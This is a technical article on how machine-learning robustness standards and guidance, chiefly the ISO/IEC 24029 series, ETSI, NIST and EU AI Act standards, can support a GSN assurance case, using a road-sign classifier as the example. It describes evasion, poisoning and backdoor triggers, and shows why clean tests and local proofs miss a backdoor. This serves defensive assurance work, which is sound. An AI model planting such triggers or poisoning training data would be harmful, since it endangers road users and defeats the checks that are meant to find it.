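# What machine-learning robustness standards and guidance can support in an assurance argument against attack

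## Assurance arguments, attacks on machine learning, and the status of the documents

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn their behaviour from data, and of defences against those attacks. Such systems include spam filters, chatbots and classifiers that read road signs, and an attacker can deliberately make any of them fail. Since about 2020 several bodies have written standards and guidance on the problem: ISO and IEC, which jointly issue international standards for information technology; ETSI, CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations; the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); the American research non-profit MITRE; and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Their documents range from a catalogue of past attacks to a method for proving mathematical properties of a neural network, and two are still drafts.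 How far they can support a decision to put a particular system into use depends on what the person making that decision has to show.

### Claim, argument, evidence

Engineers often set out such a decision as an *assurance case*: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. In many industries the writing, review and acceptance of such a case is a central step in safety approval. A safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe, a security case that it has certain security properties. Here is a very small one, for a lift:

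- Claim: The lift car does not move while its doors are open.
- Argument: The motor draws its current through a switch that only closed doors can press, so open doors cut the current.
- Evidence: The wiring diagram, and the record of 10,000 test cycles in which the motor never ran with the doors open.

A claim here is a statement that can be true or false and needs support from evidence or further claims. The claim about the lift may turn out false even if the evidence for it is flawless. For example, after ten years the switch contacts may weld together, so that the motor runs with the doors open. Assurance engineers use the word *defeater* for a specific reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might fail, such as the welded contacts.

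In a real case claims rest on other claims, several layers deep, and prose tends to hide the joints. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing them. Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s, under the influence of Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, maintains it. Version 3, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), is the latest that the club lists on its page for *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) Standard*. The notation has six core elements:

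- A goal, drawn as a rectangle, holds one claim, written as a full sentence.
- A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how the goals below it add up to the goal above.
- A solution, drawn as a circle, points to an item of evidence. It makes no claim of its own, so its text is a noun phrase such as "record of door tests".
- A context fixes the scope of a goal or strategy, or defines a term in it.
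- An assumption, an oval marked A, holds a statement that the author leaves unsupported on purpose.
- A justification, an oval marked J, gives the author's reason for a claim or for a line of argument.

Lines with a solid arrowhead run from a goal down to whatever supports it, and lines with a hollow arrowhead attach contexts, assumptions and justifications. The rules forbid loops, so no goal can end up supporting itself. A hollow diamond marks a goal the author has left undeveloped.

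Two further rules matter when the argument has to account for an attacker. An author who draws two goals under a third claims that the two together are *sufficient* to establish it, which is a much stronger claim than that they are relevant to it. A context or an assumption applies to the entire argument beneath the element it is attached to, whereas a justification applies only to that element. If the top of a security case carries the assumption that the attacker has no copy of the model, every result below depends on that assumption, including results whose authors never considered it.

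SCSC states that using GSN does not establish that the claims in a diagram are true, but it does help a reader find and challenge weak steps in the argument. The club recommends reviewing a case by argument and counter-argument, and version 3 added notation for showing a defeater next to the part of the argument it attacks. People who find GSN too heavy can use claim trees, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats as a simplified form of GSN.

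### Attackers who search

The 10,000 lift tests are informative because nobody was trying to make the switch fail. Attackers do try to make machine-learning systems fail, and they can do so in more than one way.

In an *evasion* attack, the attacker changes a trained model's input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, a few strips of tape on a stop sign can make a classifier report a speed limit, even though a human driver still sees a stop sign. An input crafted for this purpose is an *adversarial example*.

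In *poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself before anyone uses the model. For example, if a developer collects training photographs from a public website, the attacker can upload several hundred pictures of give-way signs labelled "priority road", and the trained classifier will confuse the two signs more often.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose the uploaded pictures show stop signs with a small yellow square in one corner, all labelled as speed limits. The classifier may learn to read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread any stop sign with the square. A test on ordinary photographs will not reveal the backdoor, since none of them contains the trigger.

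StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, also lists confidentiality attacks, and NIST classifies attacks in much finer detail. For a sign reader, theft of the model matters mainly because an attacker can practise on the stolen copy in private.

Attacks differ from random errors because an attacker can practise. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an image and *y* the true type of the sign. The ordinary error rate is the probability that *f(x)* ≠ *y* when *x* comes from normal traffic. Let *S(x)* be the set of versions of *x* that the attacker can produce, including *x* itself. The error rate under evasion is the probability that at least one *x′* in *S(x)* gives *f(x′)* ≠ *y*. This rate is never lower than the ordinary rate, and it can be far higher because a single misclassified image in a very large set counts as an error.

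Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand possible alterations to a stop sign fools the classifier. If dirt, snow and peeling paint act like random alterations, they will fool it 0.1% of the time. An attacker who tries random alterations on a copy of the model will find one that works with probability 1 − 0.999ᵏ after *k* independent tries, which is about 50% at 693 tries and 99% at about 4,600. A computer can run that many tries quickly. An attacker who has the model's internals can also calculate which changes push the output the wrong way, and would normally need far fewer tries. The attacker can then put the successful pattern on a real sign, where it may work on every car that uses the same classifier.

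The calculation somewhat overstates what the attacker can do. Tape that works in a simulation may not work at dusk, from an angle or at 80 km/h, and an attacker without a copy of the system has to experiment on real roads. A security claim therefore means little unless it comes with a *threat model*, which states the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker against whom the claim holds.

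ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the overview that opens a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, treats adversarial examples as signs of malfunctions built into the networks. It reports that these malfunctions are not simple to fix and that the known measures help only to a certain degree. That judgement may be dated, but a writer who claims that a repair has removed the problem, and not just the one example an attacker found, still needs evidence.

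### A classifier that reads road signs

The single example for testing the documents is a car with a forward camera and a driver-assistance system. An image classifier assigns the picture of each sign to one type from a fixed list. The system shows the current speed limit on the dashboard and warns a driver who is about to pass a stop sign. The attacker can alter roadside signs and can slip images into the training set, because the developer gets part of it from outside suppliers. The attacker cannot change the car's software.

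The top of a GSN structure for this system might look as follows:

- Goal G1: The classifier reads road signs correctly at the required rate when an attacker alters signs or adds training images.
- Context C1: The roads, countries, cameras and light conditions for which the developer intends the system.
- Context C2: The threat model.
- Assumption A1: The attacker cannot change the software in the car.
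- Strategy S1: Argue over each route that the attacker can use.
- Goal G2: The classifier reads altered signs correctly at the required rate.
- Goal G3: Images that the attacker adds to the training set do not bring the classifier below the required rate.

G2 and G3 have no support yet, so each would carry the hollow diamond. The sketch has two weaknesses. First, somebody must choose and defend a number for "the required rate". Second, G2 and G3 appear as separate branches but overlap, because a backdoor enters through the training set and does its harm through an altered sign. If the test team for G2 tries tape, graffiti and faded paint but not a yellow square, the classifier passes, and the evidence under G2 is accurate but insufficient. An author could address this by making G2 depend on G3 or by giving backdoors their own goal. Published argument patterns offer ready-made structures for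 such choices.

### What each type of document can do

Each goal in the sketch will need evidence, and each step will need a reason why a reviewer should accept it. The evidence or reasons a document can contribute depend first on its type.

Standards bodies publish *technical reports* to inform. ISO/IEC describes its 2021 overview, TR 24029-1, as background on existing methods. It contains no requirements, so a developer cannot comply with it. CEN-CENELEC adopted the same text as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), which has a European number but is still background. ETSI's 2020 problem statement on securing AI and its later report on security testing, TR 104 066, are also informative documents, as is the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*. A writer can borrow the taxonomy's terms for a threat model, but it is worth naming the exact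 file, since NIST issued a corrected version in April 2025 and noted another error that June.

A *technical specification* or a *standard* sets requirements that a product or an organisation can be checked against. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) began as a specification, TS 104 223. In its announcement, ETSI (2025) counts 13 core principles, which expand to 72 trackable ones across five phases of a system's life. ETSI then put a revised text to a vote of national standards organisations, and it became a European Standard, EN 304 223. The vote gives the text more authority, though its subject is the same.

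ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), Part 2 of the series, is a full International Standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods, meaning mathematical proof. A team can follow the standard faithfully and find that its classifier is fragile, so "assessed according to ISO/IEC 24029-2" describes the team's work and does not support a claim that the product is robust.

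Drafts need even more care. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 (2025), on statistical methods, opens with a warning that it may change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026.

Auditors work from a *criteria catalogue*, such as the BSI's AI cloud criteria. The cloud provider describes its controls, an independent auditor checks them against the criteria, and customers can cite the auditor's report. A *knowledge base* such as MITRE ATLAS describes techniques and incidents but sets no requirements. It can support a claim that an attack is realistic, but not a claim that a given product withstands the attack.

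A *harmonised standard* has a different legal status from all of these. The European Commission requests it to support an EU act and cites it in the Official Journal, after which conformity with the standard gives a presumption of conformity with the matching part of the act. Being a European Standard is not enough to have this effect. For example, the Estonian register's entry for ETSI's EN version of the *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements* (2025) has "None" under directives and regulations.

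On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced its first citation of a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard, EN 18286:2026, covers the duty to run a quality management system. Resistance to attack falls under Article 15. The candidate standard for that article, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, 2026), covers cybersecurity specifications for AI systems and is still a draft. Its public enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026.

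According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards can, as a temporary exception, skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with comments from the enquiry left for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, its first edition could appear soon but with known objections unresolved, and a reviewer of an assurance case would do well to look them up. The late arrival of harmonised standards was one reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but the legislator set fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, that do not depend on when the standards are published.

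The table lists the documents by issuer. It includes ISO/IEC 18045, a security evaluation method that provides a way to score an attacker's strength.

| Document | Issuer | Type | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24029-1, robustness of neural networks, overview | ISO/IEC | Technical report | March 2021 | Published; European adoption December 2023 |
| 24029-2, formal methods | ISO/IEC | International Standard | August 2023 | Published |
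| DIS 24029-3, statistical methods | ISO/IEC | Draft International Standard | December 2025 | Draft; voting closed April 2026 |
| 18045, security evaluation method | ISO/IEC | International Standard | 2022 | Published |
| AI 100-2 E2025, attack taxonomy | NIST | Informative report | March 2025 | Published; corrected April 2025 |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Knowledge base | Since 2021 | Under continuous revision |
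| GR SAI 004, problem statement | ETSI | Group report | December 2020 | Published |
| TR 104 066, security testing | ETSI | Technical report | 2024 | Published |
| TS 104 223, baseline requirements | ETSI | Technical specification | April 2025 | Published; basis of EN 304 223 |
| EN 304 223, baseline requirements | ETSI | European Standard | 2025 | Valid in Estonia since 31 December 2025; no link to an EU act there |
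| AI cloud criteria (AIC4) | BSI | Criteria catalogue | 2021 | Published |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity of AI systems | CEN-CENELEC | Draft European Standard | May 2026 | Draft; enquiry closed July 2026 |
| EN 18286, quality management | CEN-CENELEC | Harmonised standard | 2026 | Cited in the Official Journal |

### What to ask of each document

SCSC describes two ways to build a case: down from the top claim, or up from the evidence already in hand. An author working up first writes down the claim that each item of evidence directly supports. For the lift, that claim would be "the motor did not run with the doors open in 10,000 test cycles", which is much weaker than "the lift car does not move while its doors are open". The author then adds higher goals, strategies and context, and checks the structure again from the top.

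The documents in the table can be read the same way, by asking what claim each one helps to support, with what evidence, and what it leaves to the writer of the argument.

The ISO/IEC overview defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". No one could show this for the sign classifier, so the writer has to replace "any" with a list of circumstances, which for a security case has to include what the attacker can do. The overview also sets out a workflow in which the assessor states robustness goals, chooses metrics, plans and conducts tests, analyses and interprets the results, and then decides whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, the work returns to an earlier step. The overview gives no figure for how robust the system needs to be, so the assessor has to decide that at the start.

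For the sign classifier, the overview supports the claim that the test plan follows a recognised sequence. In the diagram, it belongs in a justification beside a strategy. It cannot go in a solution under G2 or G3, because it contains no evidence about this classifier. A solution there needs a record of work done on the classifier or its training set, such as a proof, a test log or an audit of the image suppliers.

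## Mathematical proof of local robustness: ISO/IEC 24029 Parts 1 and 2

For goal G2, the correct reading of altered signs, the strongest evidence a developer can hope for is a mathematical proof that no alteration of a specified kind makes the classifier misread a given picture. A small colour picture of a sign, 32 pixels by 32, consists of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 255. If an attacker may move each value up or down by at most two steps, there are up to 5³⁰⁷² possible pictures, a number with more than 2,100 digits. Testing cannot provide such a proof because it can try only a few million of these pictures. A mathematical proof can cover all of them because it is based on the formula the classifier computes.

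### Proof among the other methods

Part 1 of the series, the 2021 overview, sorts the ways of assessing robustness into three families. Applied to the sign classifier, they answer different questions:

| Family | Basis | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Performance measured on chosen datasets | How far does accuracy fall when the signs carry graffiti? |
| Formal | Proof of a property over a set of inputs | Does the answer stay the same for every picture in this set? |
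| Empirical | Experiment, observation and expert judgement | Do test drivers find the warnings acceptable on unfamiliar roads? |

ISO/IEC separates statistical from empirical methods by whether other people can reproduce the result. Two laboratories with the same dataset should compute the same accuracy, but two groups of test drivers may well disagree. According to Part 1, each family of methods gives only partial indicators of robustness, which the assessor has to combine. In an assurance case, that combination is a strategy that the writer has to defend.

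In the overview's workflow, the assessor chooses the method at the planning step, after any required stakeholder approval of the goals and metrics. That step produces a testing protocol that gives the rationale, objectives, design and proposed analysis of the tests. Planning before testing matters especially for proofs, because a team that runs its verification tool first and then picks the largest change the tool could handle can always report success.

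The overview also warns against vague goals. A network may meet the goal "robust to inputs dissimilar to the training data" for some inputs and fail it for others. ISO/IEC's improved version specifies that the inputs come from the same domain and names the metrics to use.

Formal methods are especially suited to assessing stability, meaning how little the output changes when the input does. The overview calls stability a strong indicator of robustness but distinguishes the two. For example, a classifier that labels every image "stop sign" is perfectly stable but useless.

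### The domain of a property

*Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2023) describes a formal assessment in three steps. The assessor builds a mathematical model that captures all possible behaviours of the system, writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and applies a formal method to both. The outcome is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

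Every such statement is about a *domain*, which ISO/IEC defines as a set of possible inputs characterised by attributes of the environment. One example in the standard is pictures of faces that are at least 40 by 40 pixels, usually with more than 70% of the face visible. For the sign classifier, the attributes might be the height of the sign in pixels, the angle of view and the light. The standard requires clearly defined attributes, but only recommends that the domain be sufficient for the task and that the training data represent the data expected in use.

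A domain can also be a small neighbourhood of one picture. Let *x₀* be a photograph of a stop sign. Its usual neighbourhood, written *B(x₀, ε)*, contains every picture in which each brightness value differs from its counterpart in *x₀* by at most ε. This ε is the perturbation bound, the largest change the proof considers. Other neighbourhoods are possible, and ISO/IEC gives the example of all rotations of the picture by up to 5 degrees.

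A property of one such neighbourhood is *local*. ISO/IEC points out that the guarantee does not extend to any other picture in the dataset. A *global* property holds for all possible inputs, and a developer can sometimes state one when each input has its own meaning. For example, an engineer can write down the valid range of each input to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, such as distance or speed. Nobody can do the same for pixels, because no list of ranges for 3,072 brightness values separates pictures of roads from noise. For image classifiers, formal assessment therefore means local proofs in practice. Readers can miss this limit because "domain" can refer both to where the car will drive and to the inputs a proof covers, which may differ enormously in size.

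### Four properties

ISO/IEC defines four robustness properties in words and notes that others may follow. The formulas below translate that wording, with *D* for the domain.

*Stability* is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input varies over the domain. For a classifier *f* and the correct type *y*, the statement is:

*f(x)* = *y* for every *x* in *D*

An assessor can also ask for the largest ε at which the statement holds on *B(x₀, ε)*. Anyone who uses a stability criterion must state the domain, the possible outputs and the expected stability. ISO/IEC recommends the criterion for any decision-making task, such as classification.

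*Sensitivity* is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. It suits networks that output a quantity *g(x)*, such as the distance to a sign in metres:

|*g(x)* − *g(x₀)*| ≤ δ for every *x* in *D*

Here the assessor must state the domain and the threshold δ. (A note in the standard's glossary has more sensitive networks *less* likely to change their outputs when the input change is informative. That contradicts the definition it accompanies and is probably a slip.)

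*Relevance* is the order of importance of the inputs for an output. Let *r_i(x)* measure the influence of pixel *i*, let *T_k(x)* be the *k* pixels with the greatest influence, and let *M* be the pixels that show the sign:

*T_k(x)* lies within *M* for every *x* in *D*

If this fails, the classifier may be relying on the pole or the trees behind the sign. The standard recommends relevance for tasks that a human can also do, because people can then judge whether the network gives the right answer for acceptable reasons. The experts may disagree, because influence can be measured in several ways and two networks with different orderings can both be acceptable. The standard therefore advises agreeing in advance on how to settle conflicts, for instance by vote.

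*Reachability* concerns what happens over many steps when a network controls something. The assessor needs a model *E* of the environment that gives the next state from the present state and the network's action. Let *o(s)* be what the sensors record in state *s*, *I* the set of starting states and *F* a set of failure states:

*s*(t+1) = *E*(*s*(t), *f*(*o*(*s*(t)))), and *s*(t) is never in *F* if *s*(0) is in *I*

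If chance affects the environment, the statement becomes an upper bound on the probability of reaching *F*. The driver-assistance system in the example only displays and warns, so a reachability proof about it would need a mathematical model of the driver. If the same classifier set the cruise control, *F* could be "more than 10 km/h above the true speed limit", and the property would be much closer to what the public cares about than a statement about pixels.

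For G2, stability is the property to prove.

### A proof small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, in place of 3,072:

- *h₁* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*)
- *h₂* = ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂*)
- score = *h₁* + *h₂* − 1

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. A positive score means "stop sign". The original picture is (1, 0), which scores 1, and the attacker may change each input by at most ε.

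Interval arithmetic carries a range of values through the network in place of a single number. With ε = 0.1 the steps are:

- *x₁* lies in [0.9, 1.1] and *x₂* in [−0.1, 0.1].
- *x₁* − *x₂* is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and at most 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The sum *x₁* + *x₂* has the same range.
- Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and *h₁* and *h₂* each lie in [0.8, 1.2].
- The score lies between 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and 1.2 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.4.

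The score is positive for every picture the attacker can make, and that is a proof.

With ε = 0.3, *h₁* and *h₂* each lie in [0.4, 1.6], and interval arithmetic puts the score in [−0.2, 2.2]. This interval includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove robustness. A score of −0.2 would need *x₂* = 0.3 to make *h₁* equal 0.4 and *x₂* = −0.3 to make *h₂* equal 0.4. No picture can meet both conditions, but interval arithmetic misses this because it computes the two ranges separately. Both ReLUs are active throughout the box, so *x₂* cancels out and the score is 2*x₁* − 1. Its true minimum is 0.4, so there is no counterexample in the box.

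With ε = 0.6, the attacker can choose the point (0.4, 0), where *h₁* = *h₂* = 0.4. The score there is −0.2, and this one counterexample is enough to refute the property.

| ε | Interval for the score | True range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.8, 1.2] | Proof |
| 0.3 | [−0.2, 2.2] | [0.4, 1.6] | Inconclusive |
| 0.6 | [−1, 3.4] | [−0.2, 2.2] | Counterexample at (0.4, 0) |

This network is stable for every ε below 0.5, but plain interval arithmetic can prove this only for ε below 0.25. Treating "not proved" as "not robust" would therefore understate the network's stable range by half. Leaving out inconclusive results would make other networks look more robust than they are.

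More computation can close the gap. We can split the box for ε = 0.3 into one half with *x₂* in [0, 0.3] and one with *x₂* in [−0.3, 0]. In the upper half, *h₁* is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and *h₂* is at least 0.7 + 0 = 0.7, so the score is at least 0.1. By symmetry, the same bound holds in the lower half, so the two bounds together prove robustness over the whole box.

### The methods in Part 2

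Interval arithmetic is the simplest case of *abstract interpretation*, which encloses the set of possible values in a shape that is easier to compute with. Because the shape contains every possible value and usually some impossible ones, the method can prove a property but cannot refute one by itself. Better shapes include fewer impossible values. For instance, *x₁* can be written as 1 + 0.3*a* and *x₂* as 0.3*b*, with *a* and *b* between −1 and 1. Carrying *a* and *b* through the calculation gives *h₁* + *h₂* − 1 = 1 + 0.6*a*, because *b* cancels. The minimum is therefore exactly 0.4, found without any splitting.

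A *solver* instead searches the box for an input with a score of zero or less. Each ReLU is either active or zero, and the network is linear within each combination of these cases, so the solver can check each combination exactly. With ε = 0.3, both ReLUs in the example are always active, so there is only one combination to check. With ε = 0.6, each ReLU can be active or zero, which gives four combinations, but both cannot be zero at once because that would require *x₁* ≤ 0. The solver finds the counterexample (0.4, 0) in the combination where both are active. Given enough time, this method always produces a proof or a counterexample.

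*Reachability analysis* checks properties over many steps. ISO/IEC distinguishes deterministic environments, where the analysis determines whether the system can reach certain states, from non-deterministic ones, where it gives a probability.

The standard's glossary defines *model checking* as the "formal expression of a theory", which is unlikely to help most readers. The term usually means checking whether a property holds in every state of a finite model. The standard describes using it for recurrent networks, which process sequences and can have infinitely many internal states. The assessor trains a finite automaton to approximate the network and checks the automaton. The proof then applies to the automaton, not directly to the network, so an assurance case also needs a claim that the approximation is good enough.

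The choice among these methods depends on the architecture. Piecewise linear networks, built from linear steps and functions such as ReLU, can be analysed with solvers, optimisation methods and several ways of computing bounds. A binarised network, whose activations take only two values, can be rewritten exactly as a Boolean formula. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, are harder to verify. ISO/IEC names their self-attention layers, in which each part of the input affects how all the others are treated, as the most challenging.

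### How large a network

ISO/IEC says that formal methods can have trouble with scale but apply to all types of neural network. Both can be true, because a method can be applied to a network and still return an inconclusive result.

The difficulty arises because *k* undecided ReLUs, meaning those that can go either way within the box, give up to 2ᵏ combinations of cases, or about 10³⁰ when *k* = 100. Modern tools avoid checking most combinations individually by discarding many at once when a bound proves them safe, but in the worst case the number to check still grows exponentially. The number of undecided ReLUs depends on ε as well as on the network. In the small example, it is zero at ε = 0.3 and two at ε = 0.6. A tool may therefore handle a network with millions of parameters for a very small ε and fail on a far smaller one for a larger ε. Any statement that verifiers can handle networks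 of a given size is incomplete without ε, the architecture and the time allowed.

Time adds up as well. At five minutes for each picture, 10,000 test pictures take about 35 days on one machine.

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a better source than the standards for the current limits of verification tools. The bibliography of Part 1, as reproduced in its Russian adoption, GOST R's *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей. Часть 1. Обзор* (2022), lists no verification paper newer than 2019. It includes Reluplex, a 2017 solver for ReLU networks, and AI2, a 2018 tool based on abstract interpretation. VNN-COMP compares current tools and reports their success rates for particular networks, properties and time limits. A developer should look there for a network like their own, and still run the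 tools on their own network.

### Proofs over the life of a system

Part 2 has criteria for the stages from design to operation. Those for design and development cover the features the network recognises and its separability, which is roughly whether it keeps the classes apart. A developer of the sign classifier might find that the network separates two speed limits too poorly for any useful ε to be proved for either, and could then collect more training pictures before anyone builds an assurance case on the model.

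For verification and validation, the topics are coverage of parts of the input domain and measurement of the impact of perturbations. The developer might divide the domain into day, dusk and rain, and prove properties around sample pictures from each, which would still cover only part of the domain.

A valid proof most easily stops applying at deployment. Engineers often convert a trained network to less precise numbers so that it runs on a cheap chip. The draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (ISO/IEC, 2025) refers to Part 2 for the effect of changing the arithmetic and of reordering numerical expressions. Suppose a chip stores *h₁* and *h₂* in steps of 0.5 and rounds down. At the point (0.7, 0.1), inside the box for ε = 0.3, the exact values 0.6 and 0.8 both become 0.5. The score falls from 0.4 to 0, so it is no longer positive,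 and the stability proof for the original network does not hold on the chip. Reordering has a subtler effect. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, which matters only when a proof has almost no margin. A cautious developer verifies the network in the form that runs in the car.

The criteria for operation cover robustness on the system's current domain and changes in robustness. If the car goes on sale in a country with different signs, or the developer retrains the classifier, the old proofs no longer apply to the images the car receives or the network it runs.

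### The claim that a proof supports

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer runs a verifier on 10,000 labelled test pictures with ε = 2 brightness steps. It returns 7,100 proofs, 900 counterexamples and 2,000 inconclusive results. The supported claim has this form:

- Goal: For each of the 7,100 pictures in list L, the classifier outputs the labelled sign type for every picture whose brightness values all lie within 2 steps of the original.
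- Context: The exact file of the trained classifier, and the arithmetic of the chip in the car.
- Context: List L, with its labels.
- Assumption: The verifier has no error that affects the results.
- Solution: The verifier's log.

The log also supports the claim that robust accuracy on the whole test set, meaning the share of pictures still classified correctly under attack, is between 71% and 91% against the best possible attack within the bound. The lower figure holds for any attack within the bound, including those nobody has invented yet. No test result can guarantee this, which is why the work can be worth 35 days of computing.

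But the guarantee holds only within the bound, so it supports G2, which is about the attacker, only if *S(x)*, the set of versions of a picture that the attacker can produce, lies entirely inside the domain of the proof. Part 2 allows a robustness specification to represent both natural and adversarial changes. It requires the assessor to state the domain but leaves the value of ε to the assessor. If ε is too small, the proof leaves out changes the attacker can make. An ε that is too large makes the requirement itself wrong, because enough changed pixels turn a genuine 30 sign into a genuine 80 sign, and the classifier should then change its answer.

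The mismatch is clearest for a sticker, which may cover 25 of the 1,024 pixels and change some of their brightness values by 200 steps. That puts it far outside *B(x₀, 2)*, so the 7,100 proofs don't apply to it. Raising ε to 200 for every pixel would make the domain include almost any picture. Part 2 allows a more suitable domain, made up of all pictures that match the original except inside one 5-by-5 square, where pixels can take any value. The square can be in 784 positions in a 32-by-32 picture, so each test picture needs that many proofs, and many may be inconclusive. If the proofs succeed, the developer has a claim about stickers up to that size, though it may not cover a sticker seen at an angle or through a dirty lens.

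Poisoned training can leave all these results intact. If the classifier has learned to read a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit, the neighbourhoods of clean stop signs may still be stable, because no picture within 2 steps of a clean sign contains the yellow square. The sticker domain would catch a trigger that fits inside the 5-by-5 square, but only on a picture the developer checks. Wrong labels can also make the results misleading, because, as ISO/IEC notes, a stability criterion relies on prior information about the expected output. If an outside supplier has labelled a give-way sign "priority road" in both the training and test sets, the verifier can prove that the classifier consistently gives the wrong answer, and the log will record a success. G3 therefore needs evidence about where the pictures and labels came from.

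Lastly, the car will meet pictures that are not in list L, and the proofs don't cover them. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't apply to another taken two metres closer. More proofs can never cover every picture, so any figure for signs on the road has to come from how the developer sampled the pictures and from the statistics of that sample.

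## Statistical tests and simulated attacks: ISO/IEC 24029-3 and ETSI TR 104 066

ISO/IEC 24029-3, still listed as a draft in June 2026, describes how to estimate a classifier's robustness from a sample of images.

In that draft, ISO/IEC separates two kinds of robustness. *In-domain* robustness concerns rare or difficult conditions within the intended use, such as a cheap microphone for a system that recognises the German of Germany. *Out-of-distribution* robustness concerns inputs from outside that use, such as Austrian German. For the sign classifier, snow on a sign is in-domain if the car is sold in snowy countries. ISO/IEC also counts adversarial examples as in-domain.

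### Five methods

The most direct of the draft's five methods measures a *performance drop*, which is accuracy on ordinary pictures minus accuracy on pictures with the difficulty of interest. Both sets need correct labels. They may differ in size and source, but the difficulty has to be the main difference between them. If the classifier correctly classifies 98% of 10,000 ordinary pictures and 93% of 1,000 pictures of signs with graffiti, the drop is 5 percentage points, with a sampling error of about 1.6 points either way. ISO/IEC's rule for passing compares the measured drop with a threshold without allowing for that error.

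If developers understand a difficulty well enough to model it, they can apply it to each picture and measure the *failure rate*, the share of pictures for which the classifier's answer changes. ISO/IEC's examples use text, such as swapping neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors or adding a random web address to a post, then checking that the output stays the same. For signs, a program could rotate each picture by 5 degrees. This test needs no labels because it compares the classifier's answers before and after the change, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer twice still passes. But the test also detects changes that leave accuracy the same. If rotation turns 30 right answers in 1,000 into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones, the performance drop is zero, although at least 6% of the answers have changed.

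*Separability metrics* estimate how far a picture is from the point where the classifier changes its answer. Let the margin *m* be the gap between the scores of the winning class and its closest rival, and let *L* be the fastest rate at which changing the picture can shrink that gap. No change smaller than *m*/*L* can alter the answer. The two-input network from the proofs above has a score of 1 at the point (1, 0), and the score falls by at most 2 per unit of change. The bound is therefore 1/2, which matches the exact result that the network is stable for every ε below 0.5.

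For a real network, *L* is usually too hard to compute exactly. The method that ISO/IEC cites estimates *L*, the steepest slope, from slopes at sampled points using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. This gives an estimate of a lower bound, which will be too high if the sample misses a steep region. ISO/IEC therefore recommends these metrics for comparing models, not as absolute assessments.

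*Statistical reliability engineering* estimates the probability that a random change of a given size breaks a property such as stability. If that probability is one in a million, plain sampling needs millions of tries to find a few failures. *Multi-level splitting* needs fewer because it works in stages. The tester estimates how often random changes cut the margin below an easy threshold, say one time in ten, then generates new changes that all fall below that threshold and estimates how often they fall below a harder one. Six stages at one in ten each give a probability of one in a million, with perhaps 1,000 samples per stage. ISO/IEC notes that such methods are not sound, meaning that they cannot prove a property holds, but they can find counterexamples.

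Under the same heading, ISO/IEC includes two measures of the classifier's uncertainty. Shannon entropy is 1 bit when the classifier splits its probability evenly between two classes, and about 0.08 bits when it gives one of them 99%. Monte Carlo dropout runs one picture through the classifier many times, with a different random set of neurons switched off each time, and measures how much the answers vary. ISO/IEC treats low values of either as a sign of robustness. This is weak evidence in a security case, because a classifier with a backdoor may be 99% sure that a stop sign with a yellow square on it is a speed limit sign.

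*Curvature analysis* rests on the hypothesis that real pictures occupy a thin, smooth surface inside the much larger space of possible pictures. The network maps this surface to another one in its output space, and in theory, a flatter output surface makes the network less sensitive to changes in the input. ISO/IEC recommends this method, too, only for comparing networks.

| Method | What it measures | Data it needs |
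|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Loss of accuracy under a difficulty | Two labelled sets, ordinary and difficult |
| Failure rate | Share of test cases that fail after a modelled change | Ordinary pictures and a program that changes them, or matched pairs |
| Separability metrics | Estimated distance to a change of answer | Pictures, and slopes of the network around them |
| Reliability engineering | Probability that a random change breaks a property | Pictures and a random generator of changes |
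| Curvature analysis | Shape of the network's output surface | Training data and the network's outputs |

ISO/IEC requires testers to assess each difficulty separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, such as graffiti at dusk.

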